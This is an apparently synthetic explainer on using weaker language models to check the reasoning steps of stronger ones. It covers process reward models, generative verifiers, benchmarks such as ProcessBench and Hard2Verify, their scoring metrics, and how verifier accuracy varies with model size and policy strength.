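# Weaker models as step verifiers for stronger reasoning models

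## What does it mean for a weaker model to check a stronger model's reasoning steps?

A step verifier is a language model that judges whether each step of another model's written reasoning is correct. Language models solve mathematics and many other problems by writing out a solution, and each sentence or paragraph of the solution counts as a step. The model that writes the solution is called the policy (some papers say generator or solver). The verifier reads the problem and the policy's steps and gives each step a verdict or a score.

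A verifier needs to check the steps because a right final answer is weak evidence of right reasoning, especially on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by open-source models and asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in each. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Proofs also require checking steps, since they have no final answer to check.

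*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as using a strong frontier model to do the checking. That works as long as a model stronger than the policy exists. When the policy is the best model available, the verifier must be either the same model or a weaker one. People can't check steps fast enough to take its place. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needed over 500 hours of expert labour for 1,860 steps, about sixteen minutes a step, while a policy in training produces thousands of solutions. How far a weaker verifier can be trusted is part of what researchers call scalable oversight, the general problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of people.

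### One solution with one wrong step

Tim drops a cable package that costs $60 a month. He takes Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but come with 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save? Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give a model's solution to this problem, which in slightly shortened form runs:

1. Tim pays $60 for cable.
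2. Netflix costs him $10.
3. Hulu and Disney Plus together cost $10 × 80% = $8.
4. His new total is $10 + $8 = $18.
5. He saves $60 − $18 = $42.

Step 3 is wrong because the policy did not account for the word "each", although the arithmetic in that step is correct. Two services at $10 each come to $20, and 80% of that is $16, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step of this solution a score, without an explanation. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score of step t is r_t = σ(f(x, s_1…s_t)), where x is the problem, s_1…s_t are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that the step is correct. A PRM that caught Tim's mistake might return 0.99, 0.99, 0.08, 0.15, 0.12 (invented numbers). A step counts as wrong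 if its score is below a cut-off, usually 0.5 according to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), and the first such step is taken as the place where the solution goes wrong. PRMs are trained on labelled steps. The labels come from human annotators or from Monte Carlo labelling, where a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the label reflects how often it succeeds.

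A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained accepted steps 1 and 2, marked step 3 incorrect, and gave the correct figure, $16. It then reworked steps 4 and 5 from that figure, got $26 and $34, marked both of the policy's versions incorrect, and answered "No" when asked whether the solution's answer was correct. Its score for a solution is the probability it gives to "Yes" at that point, averaged over 32 separately written checks. Here the score was 0.0015. A classifier that scored only the whole solution, with no written checking, gave it 0.999. These are whole-solution scores on an example chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often each kind of verifier fails.

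PRMs and generative verifiers overlap. ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), writes a long check and gives a verdict on every step, so it is both. One of the verifiers in *ScalePRM* (2025) writes "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, with no reasoning in between.

A generative verifier can also reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the total time she spent editing. The policy correctly adds the times to get 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12% instead of 20%. The verifier correctly rejects the solution, but it also rejects the addition because 90 minutes should first be converted to 1.5 hours, even though it then gets the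 same total of 7.5 hours.

So how well did it do? That depends on the task, and Pandit and colleagues separate three:

- **Step-level:** the verifier judges every step. On Carol's song it got two steps out of three right.
- **Whole-solution:** the verifier judges the solution as a unit, which is correct only if every step is (or, in many papers, if the final answer is). Here it was right.
- **First-error identification:** the verifier names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. Here it was wrong, since it named step 2 and the mistake is in step 3.

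*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the last task formally. For a solution of T steps, the verifier picks a position j between 1 and T+1, where T+1 means "no error". Much of the literature prefers this task because it doesn't require deciding whether steps like Tim's fourth and fifth, which follow correctly from a wrong number, are themselves wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues consider this ambiguous and score only the earliest mistake. Pandit and colleagues count any step that derives from a mistake as wrong, which gives Tim's solution three wrong steps. Step-level figures from different papers may therefore differ for the same text.

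### What the verdicts are for

Verdicts have three main uses. The simplest is best-of-N, in which the policy writes many solutions to one problem and the verifier picks the best. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a model based on GPT-4 and used a PRM to choose one. The chosen solution had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems in a representative subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. This was more accurate than choosing by majority vote or with a reward model that scores whole solutions.

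Choosing between solutions requires reducing each solution's step scores to a single number, which can be done in several ways. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as accurate probabilities. *SCAN* (2025) takes the lowest score. Khalifa and colleagues take the last score for the PRMs they compare with ThinkPRM.

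The verifier can also score steps while the policy is still generating a solution. In Khalifa and colleagues' beam search, the policy proposes four candidate next steps for each of several partial solutions. The verifier scores the candidates, the search keeps the best, and the cycle repeats for at most twenty steps. The verifier therefore has to judge partial solutions without seeing a final answer. If it rejects a good step, the policy never completes the solution that would have followed from it.

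The third use is training, where the verifier's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning and the policy changes to earn more of it. The survey by Zheng and colleagues gives Math-Shepherd as an early case, a verifier whose step scores served as rewards for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-N, the verifier's mistakes lead to wrong answers on some problems but don't change the policy. In training, the policy moves towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including steps it scores highly by mistake.

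### Weaker in which respect?

A verifier can be called "weaker" because it has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, than the model it checks. The term can also refer to a lower solve rate, which is the share of attempts in which a model reaches the correct answer to a problem. Zhou and colleagues estimate solve rates by having each model attempt each problem 64 times.

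Parameter count and solve rate can rank two models differently. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model from a few years ago solves 40% of a set of competition problems, and a newer 8-billion-parameter model solves 60%. If the older model checks the newer one, the verifier is stronger by parameter count but weaker by solve rate. Something similar may be happening in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen2.5-72B judges solutions by Qwen3-32B, which they use as an example of a strong policy. Qwen3-32B is the later model but has fewer than half the parameters, so size alone doesn't determine which of the two is weaker.

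A model's solve rate depends on the set of problems, so a verifier can have a lower average solve rate than the model it checks and still be better at solving a particular problem. Some verifiers have no solve rate because they can't attempt problems. Building a typical PRM means replacing the part of a language model that writes text with a part that outputs a probability, so the best one can do is measure the solve rate of the original language model.

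Verifiers also differ in how much computing they use, which is separate from their size and solve rate. A PRM reads a solution once. ThinkPRM may write up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of checking, and it can use more computing by averaging several independent checks or by going back over its own check after a prompt such as "Let me double check". The computing needed per token grows roughly in line with a model's parameters. By that rule, a 14-billion-parameter verifier that writes 8,192 tokens uses more than five times the computing of a 70-billion-parameter PRM that reads a 300-token solution. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that two recent DeepSeek systems check every candidate proof 64 times, so one Olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls. When a small verifier matches a large one, the comparison therefore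 also depends on how much computing each used.

### Scoring a verifier

Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier because most steps are correct. In the 1,000 examples that Khalifa and colleagues used to train ThinkPRM, 92.3% of the steps were labeled correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would be 92.3% accurate on them.

Researchers therefore look at correct and wrong items separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct steps or solutions that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Rejecting a correct item is a false rejection, and accepting a wrong one is a false acceptance. These terms are less ambiguous than "false negative" and "false positive" because papers differ on which class is positive. Pandit and colleagues treat a correct step as positive, while *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with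 Generative Reward Models* (2025) labels errors as 1 and calls them positive.

Two summary figures combine the rates:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low. A verifier that accepts nearly everything might have a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.10. Its balanced accuracy would be 1.08 / 2 = 0.54, slightly better than random guessing, but its balanced F1 would be 0.196 / 1.08, or about 0.18. Pandit and colleagues report step-level figures of 54.28 and 18.37 (out of 100) for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and working backwards from them gives almost exactly those two rates. The same formulas apply in first-error identification, but rejecting a wrong solution counts as correct only if the verifier also identifies the step where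 the first error occurs.

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 treat the two kinds of failure alike, but which kind matters more depends on how the verifier is used. Suppose the policy is right 60% of the time and the verifier filters its solutions with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.10, now measured on whole solutions. Of every 1,000 solutions, it accepts 588 correct ones and 360 wrong ones, so 62% of the accepted solutions are correct. Verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the policy's own accuracy, is 2 percentage points. If the rates are swapped, balanced accuracy and balanced F1 stay the same, but the verifier accepts 60 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones. Now 88% of the accepted solutions are correct, and the gain is 28 points. This verifier rejects nine out of ten correct solutions, which hardly matters if the policy can easily write more but matters a great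 deal if it can't. A balanced score reflects how lopsided a verifier is but not in which direction, so one needs the TPR and TNR themselves.

### Ten steps in a row

Small error rates per step become large ones per solution. Suppose a verifier accepts each correct step with probability 0.97, independently of the others. It accepts every step of a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 0.74, so it wrongly rejects 26% of these solutions. At twenty steps, it wrongly rejects 46%. To accept 95% of correct ten-step solutions, it would need to accept about 99.5% of correct steps. Ten steps is not especially long, since the Olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench average between seven and nine steps and some run past fifteen.

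Rejecting sound steps can also make a verifier look better at catching wrong solutions than it is. Suppose the same verifier catches a wrong step only 10% of the time and checks a ten-step solution in which only one step counts as wrong. The solution passes if the verifier misses the mistake (0.90) and accepts the nine sound steps (about 0.76), which has a probability of about 0.68. The verifier therefore rejects 32% of such solutions, three times its step-level TNR, mostly because it rejected a sound step. It passes 74% of correct solutions and 68% of wrong ones, so it can barely tell them apart, even though a whole-solution TNR of 0.32 would look like modest skill at finding errors.

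In practice, a verifier's verdicts on different steps are not independent. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM has marked one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark the following ones incorrect too. If false rejections cluster like this, they fall on fewer solutions, and more than 74% of correct ten-step solutions get through. The 74% figure is best taken as an illustration of how quickly false rejections add up as solutions get longer.

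The same multiplication can change which solution best-of-N selects. When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, a ten-step solution with every step at 0.97 scores 0.74. It loses to a three-step solution with two steps at 0.97 and one doubtful step at 0.80, which scores 0.75. Under the lowest-score rule, the same step scores make the ten-step solution win, 0.97 to 0.80.

### Why a weaker checker might be enough

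For some problems, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a filled grid takes about a minute. The checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can still be certain whether the solution is right.

Freivalds' algorithm does something similar for square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. To check a claim that A times B equals C, it picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³. For matrices with a thousand rows, that is three million instead of a billion, so a machine too slow to compute the product could still check it. A correct product always passes, and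 a wrong one passes with probability at most one half. Ten rounds with fresh random columns therefore miss a wrong product less than once in a thousand times.

Other claims offer no such shortcut. If a step states from memory the year of a treaty or the exact conditions under which a theorem holds, the checker can't detect a mistake from the form of the claim. It has to know the fact or look it up; otherwise it is guessing. Olympiad proofs contain many steps that are partly like this because they rely on named results, and Pandit and colleagues' annotators rejected a step if it stated such a result wrongly.

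Checking an ordinary step of mathematical reasoning can require a fair part of the work of solving the problem. Tim's third step looks easy to check, but a verifier that only recomputes $10 × 80% gets $8 and misses the mistake. To find it, the verifier has to go back to the problem, notice the word "each", and work out what the bundle should have cost. The people who annotated ProcessBench had a similar difficulty. They were only asked to find mistakes in finished solutions, but when they were unsure of the right approach they became hesitant, and both their speed and the quality of their annotations suffered. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues eventually gave them reference solutions to work from.

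## How much does step-checking accuracy gain from a larger verifier?

Larger models usually solve more problems, so if checking a step takes some of the same work as solving, a larger verifier should check better. Two benchmarks in which humans marked the mistakes can be used to test this. On ProcessBench, whose solutions come from models that were weak to middling by 2025 standards, larger verifiers mostly do much better than smaller ones from the same family (models that one developer built in roughly the same way at several sizes). On Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from frontier models, the gains are mostly small, and in some families a larger verifier does worse.

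### ProcessBench: size usually helps

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues took the problems for ProcessBench from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad level). Twelve open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters wrote the solutions. A solution was included only if three annotators identified the same first mistake or agreed that there was none. If the first three disagreed, up to two more annotated the solution. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. The discarded solutions were probably among the hardest to judge, so verifiers may score slightly higher on ProcessBench than they would on an unfiltered set.

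The task is first-error identification. The researchers prompted general-purpose models to name the first wrong paragraph, took the most common of eight answers, and scored the result by balanced F1. Averaged over the four problem sets, the scores were as follows (7B means 7 billion parameters):

| Family | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 11.1 | – | – | 29.1 |
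| Llama-3.1 | 5.1 | – | – | 52.7 |
| Qwen2 | 13.6 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | – | – | 45.5 |

In every family the largest model beats the smallest, by 18 to 49 points. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues conclude that error identification improves with size. That is a fair summary, but the improvement isn't steady in Qwen2.5, the only family with four sizes. Accuracy rises almost 20 points from 7B to 14B, falls 3 from 14B to 32B, and rises 12 from 32B to 72B. The 72B model's lead over the 7B model was also smaller on harder problems, at 25 points on Omni-MATH compared with 40 on GSM8K.

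In many of these comparisons, the verifier is no weaker than the model that wrote the solution. For example, Qwen2.5-72B checks solutions by Qwen2-1.5B, which has far fewer parameters and almost certainly a lower solve rate. Even on Omni-MATH, where the researchers left out the weakest policies, models of 70B or more wrote only 471 of the 1,000 solutions. The averages in the table combine cases where the verifier is weaker with cases where it isn't, so they show how size affects step-checking in general, not how it affects weaker verifiers in particular.

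Accuracy also depends on how the verifier was trained. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers), scored 71.5. That is 22 points above Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size, and 10 above Qwen2.5-72B. The gain was even larger when Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a process reward model (PRM) on human step labels. It scored 56.5, compared with 19.9 for the same model when only prompted and 45.5 for the prompted Qwen2.5-Math-72B.

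A newer verifier can outscore a much larger, older one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on ProcessBench without their long-reasoning mode. With the same basic prompt, the 1.7B model scored 20.9 and the 8B model scored 65.9. Qwen2.5-72B, a generation older, scored 59.7 in the same study, and it used about 53 trillion arithmetic operations per solution, compared with 17 trillion for Qwen3-8B. Rewording the prompt to ask for more criticism raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.9, close to Qwen3-14B's 71.6.

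### Hard2Verify: frontier proofs, graded step by step

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify, released in October 2025, from 80 problems in recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions, and the researchers kept 200 after removing badly formatted ones. Fifty-two annotators graded these, spending an average of 90 minutes on each, and every solution then went through three rounds of review. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 were wrong.

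This is harder than ProcessBench, partly because most of the questions (78.5%) are open-ended, so the verifier usually can't just check a short final answer. Steps must also be properly supported, so if a policy cites a theorem without meeting its conditions, the step is wrong even if its conclusion is true. The open models that Pandit and colleagues tested as verifiers probably all solve fewer of these problems than GPT-5. How they compare by parameter count is unknown, because the developers of the three policies don't publish it.

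The benchmark has 1,860 steps but fewer independent data points, because a step that builds on a mistake also counts as wrong. A verifier that misses an early mistake will tend to miss the later steps that depend on it. The published rates are consistent with 42 fully correct solutions and 158 with at least one wrong step, or about five wrong steps per flawed solution. On the whole-solution and first-error tasks, a different verdict on one correct solution changes a verifier's TPR by 2.4 points, so a gap of a few points between two verifier sizes means little by itself.

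### Larger verifiers on frontier proofs

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. These are the balanced F1 scores on all three tasks for five families that they tested at more than one size (for Qwen3, only the models that use all their parameters for every token):

| Verifier | Step-level | Whole-solution | First-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
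| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9 | 70.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 63.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 44.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.6 | 63.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 7.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |

Step-level accuracy rises by less than 4 points from the smaller to the larger gpt-oss model (OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models), although the larger has six times the parameters. Qwen3's accuracy stays flat from 8B to 32B. The middle Qwen2.5 model scores far higher than both the smaller and the larger one, and the 72B Qwen2.5-Math PRM scores lower than the 7B one. Skywork-PRM gains 21 points from 1.5B to 7B, but the larger model rejects more correct steps as well as more wrong ones, and still accepts wrong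 steps more often than correct ones.

The two gpt-oss models differ less in effective size than their names suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3.6 billion in the 20B model and 5.1 billion in the 120B. By that measure, the larger model is only 1.4 times as big, so a small gain might be all one should expect. If so, comparing the two can't show much about the effect of a sixfold increase in the parameters used per token.

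The size effect also depends on the task. The larger gpt-oss model leads by 0.4 points on whole solutions and by 15 on first errors. Much of that 15-point lead comes from how the prompt asks for the first error. When Pandit and colleagues worked out the first error from the verifier's step-by-step verdicts rather than asking for it directly, the smaller model rose to 57.8 and the larger to 64.8, a lead of 7 points. Among the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, the 72B model trails the smaller one at step level but leads on whole solutions and first errors.

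That first-error lead of almost 5 points is fragile, though, because it may rest on only four solutions out of a hundred. The published rates for these two PRMs are consistent with a smaller test set of 18 correct solutions and 82 flawed ones. On that set, the 72B PRM would have identified the first error in 23 flawed solutions and the 7B in 21, and they would have accepted 10 and 8 correct solutions respectively.

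Differences between model families are much larger than differences within them. At step level, gpt-oss-20B beats Qwen2.5-72B by 45 points and Llama-3.3-70B (18.4) by 53. Kimi K2, with about a trillion total parameters, scores 42.8. Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 (24.7) all answer without long reasoning, and none scores above 48. The reasoning models score above 50, except GLM-4.5-Air (29.4). Reasoning effort also matters within the gpt-oss family, where the 120B model on its lowest setting scores below the 20B model on its highest.

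Longer reasoning uses more computing, but total computing doesn't explain the differences in accuracy either, according to figures from Zhou, Zhou and colleagues. On first-error identification in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B used about 71 trillion operations per solution and scored 8.4. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode used about the same amount, 73 trillion, and scored 22.4. gpt-oss-20B on its low setting used 5 trillion and scored 31.4. Something in how developers trained the newer models makes them better checkers for a given amount of computing, and neither parameter counts nor operation counts capture it.

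### Weaker verifiers accept nearly everything

Verifiers that score 20 or 30 go wrong by accepting incorrect steps. Pandit and colleagues plotted TPR and TNR for every prompted verifier and found that, from the strongest to the weakest, TNR falls towards 0 while TPR rises towards 1. Across the 23 models, step-level TPR stays between 84% and 98%, but TNR ranges from 79% for GPT-5 down to 10% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the models all accept most correct steps but differ widely in how many incorrect steps they reject. At these rates, GPT-5 would accept about 64% of the benchmark's 1,860 steps and Llama-3.3-70B about 95%, when 58% are correct.

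The pattern explains the strange results for Qwen2.5. The 7B model accepts 84% of correct steps and 87% of wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no useful information. The 14B model accepts 88% of correct steps and 67% of wrong ones, so it can tell them apart to some extent. The 72B model accepts more of both, 97% and 85%, and is worse at telling them apart. Its balanced accuracy is 56.0, against 60.5 for the 14B model, so the drop in balanced F1 isn't just due to how that metric penalises lopsided verifiers.

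Pandit and colleagues give two examples of flawed steps that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open verifier, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equality at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left out the case where a certain integer is even. Neither step contains a false calculation, so a verifier has to notice that something is missing, and there is little sign of that in the step itself.

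Small verifiers can also miss plain arithmetic mistakes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B accepted a wrong step on ProcessBench, its written check often repeated the policy's working without redoing it. In one case, the policy had simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, a sum that an 8-billion-parameter model can do. The researchers suspect that the model often settles on a verdict first, then writes the check to justify it. If so, a lack of mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the weakness of small verifiers.

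A verifier can also raise its balanced F1 by becoming stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong. When Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a more critical prompt on Hard2Verify, its first-error TNR rose from 12.8% to 18.0% and its TPR fell from 94.0% to 78.6%. Balanced F1 rose from 22.4 to 29.1, while balanced accuracy fell from about 53 to 48. A difference in balanced F1 between two model sizes may likewise come partly from how lenient each model is.

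Newer models are still lenient. The best verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of flawed proofs for the right reason.

### From 78.3 to 37.3

In Pandit and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on first-error identification in ProcessBench, the highest of any PRM, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Prompted models also scored lower on Hard2Verify, with Llama-3.3-70B falling from 58.0 to 2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B from 61.2 to 16.4.

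The stronger policies may have caused this drop, but the problems are also harder, most have no short answer, and the annotators demanded full justification. Measuring how much each difference contributed would require varying them one at a time. The PRM's lower score is also probably based on only about a hundred solutions, though a fall of 41 points is too large to attribute to chance.

Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 32.6 on ProcessBench to 16.0 on Hard2Verify, a much smaller loss than that of the 72B model. As a result, the 72B model's lead shrank from almost 29 points to less than half a point. The ProcessBench scores come from a vote over eight answers and the Hard2Verify scores from one, but voting can hardly account for a change this big. A developer who chose the 72B model for its ProcessBench lead would have gained almost nothing on frontier proofs from using ten times the parameters.

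Scores for newer models don't make the answer much clearer. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran Hard2Verify's step-level task in August 2026. With Pandit and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With a different prompt that asks for a list of specific defects and their severity, it scored 83.9, about ten points above Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both scored between 69 and 70.

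Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 in the original study. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to be 14 points worse at checking proofs, so the prompt is the more likely cause. With the new prompt, gpt-oss-120B scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and so at least 5 points below its own original 74.6. This drop is larger than the step-level gap between the two gpt-oss models. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared to estimate the effect of size, even on the same benchmark.

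### The same training at seven sizes

A cleaner test would hold the training recipe fixed and change only the size. Chen, Wang and colleagues come closest in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI-26). They built PRMs in the usual way from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with size among the smaller models and more slowly among the larger ones, which they describe as diminishing returns.

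Chen and colleagues divide the compute used to train a PRM into the language model's original training and its later training as a PRM. They vary the first through model size. If every size is trained on the same amount of text, compute grows in proportion to parameter count, so the 72B model takes 144 times as much as the 0.5B one. They also track accuracy over about 5,000 steps of PRM training, where it stays flat at first, then jumps, then rises slowly. They plot accuracy against parameter count but fit no equation to the curve, so the study shows the general shape of the relationship without establishing the rate at which accuracy grows with size.

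The shape of the curve may not reflect step-checking accuracy either, because the main measure is best-of-N, which scores final answers rather than verdicts on steps. Best-of-N has a ceiling that the verifier can't raise. If a policy writes eight solutions to each problem and at least one is right on 90% of problems, no PRM can push accuracy above 90%, and a PRM that already reaches 85% can gain at most 5 points. The curve would flatten near the ceiling even if step-level accuracy kept rising steadily.

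Other work finds no flattening at smaller sizes. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tested untrained verifiers built on Qwen3 models, which chose among 128 solutions to problems from MATH. The chosen answer was right 62.2% of the time with a 0.6B verifier, 68.0% with 1.7B and 79.0% with 4B. The step from 1.7B to 4B is proportionally smaller than the step from 0.6B to 1.7B, but it brought almost twice the gain. The trained generative verifiers of Zhang and colleagues also improved with size across three Gemma models, both in whole-solution accuracy and in best-of-N. These verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems and tested on competition problems, so the larger ones generalized better to harder problems.

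### PRIME: small models match large ones until the derivation matters

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that tests verifiers on whole solutions to university problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The verifier is given the correct final answer and should accept a solution only if it reaches that answer through a sound derivation. Experts labelled all 2,530 solutions.

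On this whole-solution task, Qwen3-4B was right 75.2% of the time, Qwen3-8B 77.3%, gpt-oss-20B 79.7% and gpt-oss-120B 81.6%. The largest model has thirty times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 6.4 points higher. A later version of Qwen3-4B, trained to reason at length, reached 81.4%, within 0.2 points of gpt-oss-120B.

The comparison is somewhat biased against gpt-oss-120B. To find hard cases, Wang, Guo and colleagues had that model judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its judgments differed. This removed every solution it could judge reliably, without doing the same for the other models, so its lead would probably be larger on an ordinary sample.

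Overall accuracy also hides differences in step-checking because a verifier that has the correct answer can get many verdicts right by comparing answers and ignoring the derivation. Math-Verify, a program that does only this, scores 65.9%. A verifier has to read the steps to catch "lucky guesses", where the answer is right but the derivation is flawed. For example, one policy used the formula for a circle's circumference to find its area and still got the right answer, 4π, because the radius was 2.

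Qwen3-4B rejected 22.1% of lucky guesses, Qwen3-8B 29.4%, gpt-oss-20B 36.8% and gpt-oss-120B 45.9%. The gap between the smallest and the largest is almost 24 points, nearly four times the gap in overall accuracy. Larger models do seem somewhat better at catching bad reasoning here, although the largest still accepts more than half of the flawed derivations. Training can also cancel the advantage of size completely. CompassVerifier-32B, which its developers trained to compare final answers, rejected only 4.7%, far fewer than Qwen3-4B, a general model an eighth of its size.

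### Is there a scaling law?

A scaling law would predict a verifier's accuracy from its size, including for models not used to fit it. A rough check of published scores finds no single rate of gain per doubling of parameters that fits all model families. On first-error identification in ProcessBench, balanced F1 rises by about 6 points per doubling in Llama-3, 9 in Qwen2.5, 15 in Llama-3.1 and 23 in Qwen2.5-Coder. At step level in Hard2Verify, the score rises by about 10 points per doubling in Skywork-PRM and 1 in both gpt-oss and Qwen2.5, but falls by about 1 in Qwen3 from 8B to 32B and 2 in the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. A separate rate for each family would be based on only two to four models.

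The choice of score adds to the spread. If a verifier with a TPR of 98% improves its TNR from 2% to 10%, it catches 8 more of every 100 wrong steps, and its balanced F1 rises from 4 to 18. The same 8-point improvement raises the score much less for a verifier that already rejects half the wrong steps. Families whose smallest member accepts nearly every step will therefore show steep gains.

The effect of size is hard to isolate because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Newer families differ from older ones in training data and in how long they reason, and both can matter more than a tenfold increase in parameters. Qwen supplies most of the families with more than two sizes, so even a regular pattern might reflect one developer's methods more than a general property of verifiers. The evidence suggests only that, among models of the same kind, a larger verifier tends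 to be better when the solutions are not too hard for it to check, and that on frontier proofs the advantage is usually small or absent.

A scaling law for weaker verifiers would need the policy's size as a second variable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) fitted an equation with both sizes, though for creative writing and not for reasoning steps. The study used judge models of 0.6B to 14B parameters to train policies of 0.6B to 8B, and a separate 32B model then rated the policies' stories on an Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players. For judges that answer without reasoning first, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for the policy, and each doubling of the policy's size with a gain of 176. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 136-point lead wins about 69% of the time.

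The equation accounts for 95% of the variation among the 16 training runs it was fitted to, but Raychev and colleagues present it only as a description of those runs. In every run, either the judge or the policy had 4 billion parameters. A theory of weaker verifiers would need data on whether doubling the judge's size helps more or less when the policy is already much larger, and the fit can't show this.

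## What happens to a fixed verifier as the policy it judges gets stronger?

A verifier's accuracy depends on which policy wrote the solutions it checks. Researchers can measure this by giving a fixed verifier solutions from policies of different strength. In the largest such comparison, the verifier rejects two thirds of the wrong solutions from a weak policy but only a sixth of those from a strong one. Most of the evidence concerns verdicts on whole solutions, so it applies only indirectly to checking steps.

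### A small verifier for a large policy

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) varied the sizes of policy and verifier separately, using GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters on GSM8K, the grade-school problem set released with the paper. The policy generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict which reached the right final answer. At test time, the policy generated 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. This verifier produces a score after every token, but its training labels depend only on the final answer, so the results apply to judging whole solutions rather than individual steps.

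Cobbe and colleagues found that a large policy with a small verifier did significantly better than a small policy with a large verifier. Verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the policy. They suggested that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to choose among a policy's solutions rather than checking them thoroughly.

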